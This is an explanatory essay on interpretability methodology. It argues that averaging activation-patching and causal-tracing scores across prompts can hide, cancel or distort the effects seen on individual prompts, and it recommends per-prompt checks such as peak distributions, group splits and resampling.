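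Suppose each landmark depends on just one MLP, which scores 0.9, but the MLP's layer varies evenly from 8 to 17 across landmarks. Each of these ten layers then averages 0.09, and the heatmap looks like distributed processing by ten weak layers. Effects of opposite sign can also cancel out. If a head scores 0.6 on half of the prompts and −0.6 on the other half, its average is zero and its cell is blank.

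When a patch scores *m* on a fraction *f* of the prompts and 0 on the rest, the mean is

$$\bar r = f\,m$$

and the heatmap shows only the product. An average of 0.3 may mean that the patch recovers 30% of the gap on every prompt, or the whole gap on 30% of the prompts.

Averaging can make a sudden transfer look gradual in residual-stream grids. Suppose a single layer moves all the relevant information from the landmark to the last token on each prompt, but the layer varies evenly from 12 to 21 across prompts. On any one prompt, the last token's column jumps from 0 to 1. The averaged column rises by 0.1 per layer over that range, because its value is the fraction of prompts on which the transfer has happened. After layer 16, the landmark and the last token both average 0.5, as if each held half of the information.

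Averaging preserves sums, so the sum of two means can sometimes rule out an explanation. In this example, the two columns add up to 1 on every prompt, so their means do too. For the model Laya, Khan and colleagues reported mean scores after layer 16 of 0.56 for the name tokens and 0.90 for the markers, which add up to 1.46. Sudden transfers at different layers can't be the whole explanation there, since some questions must have had high scores in both places. If the means had added up to 1, we couldn't have told from them whether sudden transfers were the whole explanation.

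### Where single facts peak

Meng and colleagues used averaged causal traces to choose which layers to edit. In GPT-J they chose six early-to-middle layers, which Hase and colleagues number 4 to 9. But when Hase and colleagues plotted the peak layer for each of their 652 facts, many of the peaks were outside that range, for example in layers 1 to 3 and 16 to 20.

The average is therefore a poor guide to where any particular fact peaks. It is harder to say how much the facts really differ, because several features of the method spread the peaks out. Incomplete windows at the ends of the network move some of them. Each fact's curve also uses the largest effect at any token, so a peak at layer 18 may come from the end of the prompt, whereas the averages behind the editing methods are for the last subject token.

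Some of the peaks may also be noise. Hase and colleagues counted a fact as known if the right answer appeared anywhere in the first 36 tokens that GPT-J generated. For their erasure task, they also required the right answer to have a probability of at least 2% as the next token, which left 489 of the 652 facts. For the other quarter, even the clean run gave the right answer a probability below 2%. When a curve stays that low, where it peaks could easily depend on which random noise corrupted the subject. Tracing each fact again with fresh noise, or with a paraphrased prompt, would show how far its peak moves.

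Hase and colleagues also looked for facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers, meaning that no more than three layers besides the peak layer reached at least half of the peak's effect. Only 74 of the 652 facts, about 11%, met this criterion. The test can't show that the other 89% depend on many layers, because each patch restored a window of five layers.

If only the MLP in layer 15 matters for some fact, the cells for layers 13 to 17 can all have the same score. One of them counts as the peak and the other four exceed the limit of three, so the fact fails the test. In practice, neighbouring layers interact and the central window may stand out, but 74 is probably still an underestimate. Single-layer patches would give a fairer count, if their effects are large enough to measure.

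### Early and late sites in single traces

The averaged traces of Meng and colleagues show a division of labour between MLPs at the early site and attention at the late one. Niu, Liu and colleagues checked how stable this division is in GPT-2 XL in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024). They write that many traces of single facts lack it, and reprint one from the appendix of Meng and colleagues' paper in which the MLPs have an effect at both sites. They do not report how many facts they examined individually or what share lacked the division.

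They also recomputed the average over many facts. The division was still there, but the MLPs had a second, weaker effect at the late site. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that their example is not a negligible anomaly. The late MLP effects don't average out to zero, but if they average 1 percentage point, say, the effect could be 1 point for every fact or 10 points for one fact in ten. The usual account would be missing a small step in the first case and wrong for a minority of facts in the second. To tell which is true, we would have to count how many individual traces show the late effect.

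Even the average pattern changed for grammatical tasks. In determiner-noun agreement ("that grocery store", not "that grocery stores"), the early MLP site and late attention site did not appear. In subject-verb agreement, attention had its strongest effect around layer 25 and MLPs had theirs in layers 30 to 35. The order was reversed for facts, where MLPs peaked around layer 17 and attention around layer 32. A heatmap that pooled facts with verb agreement would probably have two MLP peaks and two attention peaks, which a reader could mistake for four steps of one process.

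### Opposite effects in successes and failures

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) measures an example of effects that cancel. It examines why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct often uses a word that the prompt forbids. Each of 2,500 prompts has an expected one-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France, and the model receives each prompt once without the prohibition and once with it. A prompt counts as a failure if the model's most likely answer under the prohibition contains the forbidden word. There were 624 failures and 1,876 successes.

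For 250 prompts, half of them failures, Rana copied the last token's residual stream from the run without the prohibition into the run with it. The scores are changes in the probability of the forbidden word:

| Patched after layer | Failures | Successes | Both groups pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–17 | less than 0.01 either way | less than 0.01 either way | less than 0.01 either way |
| 18–19 | −0.01 to 0.00 | +0.01 to +0.03 | between 0.00 and +0.02 |
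| 20–23 | −0.14 to −0.05 | +0.01 to +0.06 | between −0.07 and +0.01 |
| 24–25 | −0.15 to −0.14 | +0.02 to +0.07 | between −0.07 and −0.03 |
| 26–27 | −0.14 to −0.11 | +0.24 to +0.38 | between +0.05 and +0.14 |

The last column is the average of the other two because the groups are equally large. The pooled plot would show a weak effect that changes sign near the end, but not the rise of 0.38 in successes or the fall of 0.15 in failures.

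The 0.38 comes from layer 27, the last of the model's 28 layers, where the patch reproduces the output of the run without the prohibition. It is therefore only the average amount by which the prohibition lowered the word's probability in these successes. The rise of 0.24 after layer 26 and the fall of 0.15 after layer 24 do measure the effect of patching at an intermediate layer.

The average for failures also hides opposite effects. Rana sorted prompts by how probable the word was without the prohibition. In failures where this probability was at least 80%, the prohibition lowered the probability of the word's first token from 0.94 to 0.86 on average, so a patch after the last layer would raise it by 0.08. In failures where the word's probability was below 20% without the prohibition, the prohibition raised it by 0.41, and the patch would lower it.

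The patched sample drew about equally from five such bands, but the top band accounts for 438 of all 624 failures and the bottom band for 62. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the average effect after the last layer would be close to zero if the bands were weighted by their share of the failures. So these patches lower the word's probability on average in the sample, but not in a typical failure.

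Splitting prompts by outcome can also create a difference between the groups. Suppose the forbidden word has a probability of 0.5 without the prohibition, and the prohibition moves it at random to 0.2 or 0.8. Most failures will come from the prompts at 0.8, and most successes from those at 0.2. Undoing the prohibition then lowers the probability by 0.3 in most failures and raises it by 0.3 in most successes, although only chance separates the two groups. Rana acknowledges that part of the gap between the outcomes follows from how the study defines failure. Splitting prompts by something fixed before the prohibition, such as the word's starting probability, avoids this problem.

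### Averaging ratios

A restoration score is a ratio, and the two common ways to average ratios can give different results. Suppose the gap between the clean and corrupted runs is 8 logits for one pair of prompts and 0.2 for another, and that a patch recovers 4 logits in the first and 0.4 in the second. The scores are 0.5 and 2, and their mean is 1.25, which would mean the patch more than restores the behaviour. Dividing the average recovery by the average gap gives 2.2/4.1, or 0.54, which would mean it restores about half.

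If *g* is the gap and *r* the score for each pair, the second method gives

$$\frac{\sum_i g_i\, r_i}{\sum_i g_i}$$

which is an average of the scores weighted by the gaps. In the example, the pair with the large gap gets 98% of the weight. This prevents a tiny denominator from dominating the result, but the average then mostly describes the prompts on which the two runs differ most. If some gaps are negative, they can cancel the positive ones and leave a tiny denominator after all. Gaps of 4 and −3.9 average 0.05.

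The order of operations also matters for the IOI circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) ablated every component outside the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found and measured how much of the logit difference remained. Averaging the logit differences before taking a percentage, as Wang and colleagues had done, gave lower scores than taking a percentage for each prompt and then averaging.

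The paper also found that the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on average but fails to do so on many individual prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. The paper warns that a circuit with such a spread may be partly tuned so that scores far above 100% offset scores below 0%.

Such a spread doesn't necessarily mean that the model uses a different mechanism for each prompt. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, so other prompts couldn't affect the result, and the quality of the circuits still varied widely. For one prompt, the error was 0.267 with 31 connections but rose to around 80 with a larger circuit, although adding connections should reduce it. The paper suggests that extremely small denominators may be the cause.

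Interactions between components can also make scores vary across prompts. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that a component's patching effect includes terms that depend on the states of other components. A head could therefore do the same thing on every prompt and still get different scores because the other heads vary. The paper proposes using the size and sign of these terms to recognise conclusions that hold only for some prompts.

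### Letting strong scores count for more

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, the study of letter counting, weights each score by its own absolute value:

$$\text{weighted mean} = \frac{\sum_i |s_i|\, s_i}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

The paper uses a weighted mean so that small or near-zero contributions don't dilute strong effects. For scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the weighted mean is 1, while the plain mean is 0.25. The zeros have no weight, so adding more of them would not change the weighted mean.

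When no score is negative, the formula reduces to

$$\text{weighted mean} = \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

where μ is the plain mean and σ² is the variance of the scores. A component therefore gets a higher score the more its effect varies between prompts. That is the opposite of what one would want from a measure of what the model generally does.

The weighting can also reverse the sign of the mean. Scores of 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.6 have a plain mean of +0.04 and a weighted mean of −0.13. The sign matters because *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* interprets negative scores as suppression of the right answer, and reports that one late-layer head in Qwen2.5-3B has a negative effect of around 10 to 15%. The component in the example has a weighted mean in that range, yet it helps on three of the four prompts. Scores for single prompts would show whether the real head does the same.

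### Combining positions

Prompts with different wording rarely have the same words at the same positions, so researchers often average over tokens with the same role. When a word is changed, the letter-counting study groups positions into those before the word, within it and after it. Meng and colleagues' categories included the first, middle and last tokens of the subject.

Averaging patching scores by token position can cancel out large effects that averaging by role would preserve. For example, "John and Mary went to the store. John gave" and "Mary and John went to the store. John gave" both have the answer "Mary". If the contrast prompt changes all the names, each heatmap might show a score of 0.6 at "Mary" and −0.5 at the first "John". Because the two names swap positions between the sentences, averaging by position gives 0.05 in both columns, while averaging by role keeps the scores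 at 0.6 and −0.5.

When scores are averaged by role, the brightness of a column depends partly on how the tokenizer splits words. If a three-token word scores 0.9 on its last token and 0 on the others, its mean is 0.3, while a one-token word with the same effect gets 0.9. The weighted mean was presumably meant to help with this, and it does give 0.9 for the three-token word. But patching all of a word's tokens together would measure the whole word's effect in both cases, and the researcher could then take a plain mean over prompts.

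Columns can also average over different sets of prompts. A subject with two tokens has no middle token, so the column for middle tokens includes only prompts with longer subjects. If patching gives different results for long subjects than for short ones, a difference between columns may come from the subjects rather than the token positions. Printing the number of prompts under each column would help readers see that the sets differ.

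### Keeping only correct answers

Before averaging, researchers often discard prompts that the model gets wrong, since a patch can't restore a behaviour the model never showed. This is reasonable, but it limits the results to prompts the model gets right. GPT-J completed only 32.6% of the facts correctly by Hase and colleagues' generous criterion, so their results describe how it handles about a third of the facts.

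Keeping only the prompts a model answers correctly also makes it harder to compare models. If one model correctly answers 900 of 1,000 questions and another only the 300 easiest, their heatmaps may differ because the questions differ. Comparing them on the 300 or so questions that both answer correctly would rule this out. The selection also hides what patching does on prompts where the model fails. If Rana had kept only prompts where the model obeyed the prohibition, the averaged plot would have given no sign that the same patch can lower the forbidden word's probability.

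A filter that seems to keep only pairs the model answers correctly may also keep some it gets wrong. The letter-counting study keeps pairs whose clean value is above 0. This value is the right count's logit minus the average logit of the two highest-scoring wrong answers. Suppose the logits of "1", "2" and "3" are 10, 9 and 6, and the right count is 2. The value is 9 − 8 = 1, so the pair can pass even though the model answers "1".

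### Checking single prompts

A researcher who has computed an averaged grid has already run every experiment needed to look behind it. The following steps mainly require saving the results:

1. Save the clean, corrupted and patched logit differences for each pair and cell. For GPT-2 small's IOI grid of 168 cells, 500 pairs give only 84,000 patched values. Then plot a dozen grids chosen at random, because examples chosen by hand are likely to be the ones that resemble the average.
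2. Plot how the peak layers are distributed over prompts, leaving out cells whose values are known in advance. For a residual-stream column that steps from 0 to 1, use the layer where the score first passes 0.5. Even a grid of pure noise has a highest cell, so repeat some prompts with a paraphrase to see how far their peaks move.
3. Report the fraction of prompts that score above a threshold, with the threshold set by patches that should have no effect. For a supposed two-stage process, count the prompts on which both layers exceed it. In the invented example at the start, with a threshold of 0.3, this is 100% for one process and 0% for two.
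4. Split the prompts by template, by other properties known beforehand, and by outcome. Give each group its own grid on the same colour scale.
5. Resample the prompts to get an interval for each cell. Draw as many prompts as there were originally, allowing repeats, and recompute the averaged grid. After 1,000 such draws, the middle 95% of a cell's values form its interval. Recording the peak layer each time also shows how stable the peak is.

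Differences between groups in the fourth step need a baseline, since two random halves of the same dataset also differ. For IOI, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found consistently higher scores when the repeated name comes first, as in "John and Mary went to the store. John gave". *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), which tests whether a circuit found on one variant of a task works on another, estimates how much such scores vary from resampling alone. With 200 prompts per variant, they typically varied by 5.6 percentage points. For one variant they varied by about 122 points, because the denominator was close to zero. In either case, a 5-point difference between templates would be weak evidence of a real effect.

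The resampling in the fifth step has to keep all the data from one prompt together. Rana generated 16 answers per prompt to measure how often the model broke the prohibition. An earlier version of the paper resampled single answers as if they were independent, and the corrected version resamples prompts. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), which patches information about a conversation partner's expertise, likewise resamples whole pairs of conversations. It also masks cells where the two unpatched runs differ by less than 0.05, which removes 20.1% of the cells. Reporting that percentage is good practice because readers can otherwise mistake a masked cell for one with no effect.

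A narrow confidence interval around the mean doesn't show that a patch has a similar effect on every prompt. If a patch scores 1 on 300 prompts and 0 on 700, the 95% interval around the mean of 0.3 runs from about 0.27 to 0.33, and no prompt has a score inside it. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats large changes under resampling as a sign that effects vary widely between inputs. Small changes don't show that effects are similar, because the mean of a large enough dataset is stable however much the effects vary.

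### When the average is the right quantity

Some questions are about averages. For example, someone choosing one layer for editing thousands of facts needs to know where edits work best on average, not the peak for any single fact. Hase and colleagues recommend an early-to-middle layer, whatever the tracing result for the individual fact. This choice is supported by the average success of edits at each layer, not by the average tracing effect.

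Averaging is also appropriate for variation that nobody wants to explain. Meng and colleagues drew random noise ten times for each statement, and averaging over the draws reduces the effect of any single one. Averaging over "store" and "school" in IOI sentences is appropriate too, provided that the choice of word makes no systematic difference.

The mean is the right summary for a claim about a population of prompts if the sample has the population's proportions or the researcher reweights the sample to match them. Rana's equal bands are useful for comparing prompts with different starting probabilities, but they don't give the average effect over all failures.

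A claim about the steps a model follows is about what happens on individual prompts. An averaged heatmap can still illustrate the claim if the caption gives the number of prompts that show the pattern. For example, the caption could report that on 460 of 500 prompt pairs, the score at the last token first passes 0.5 within two layers of where the average score does.
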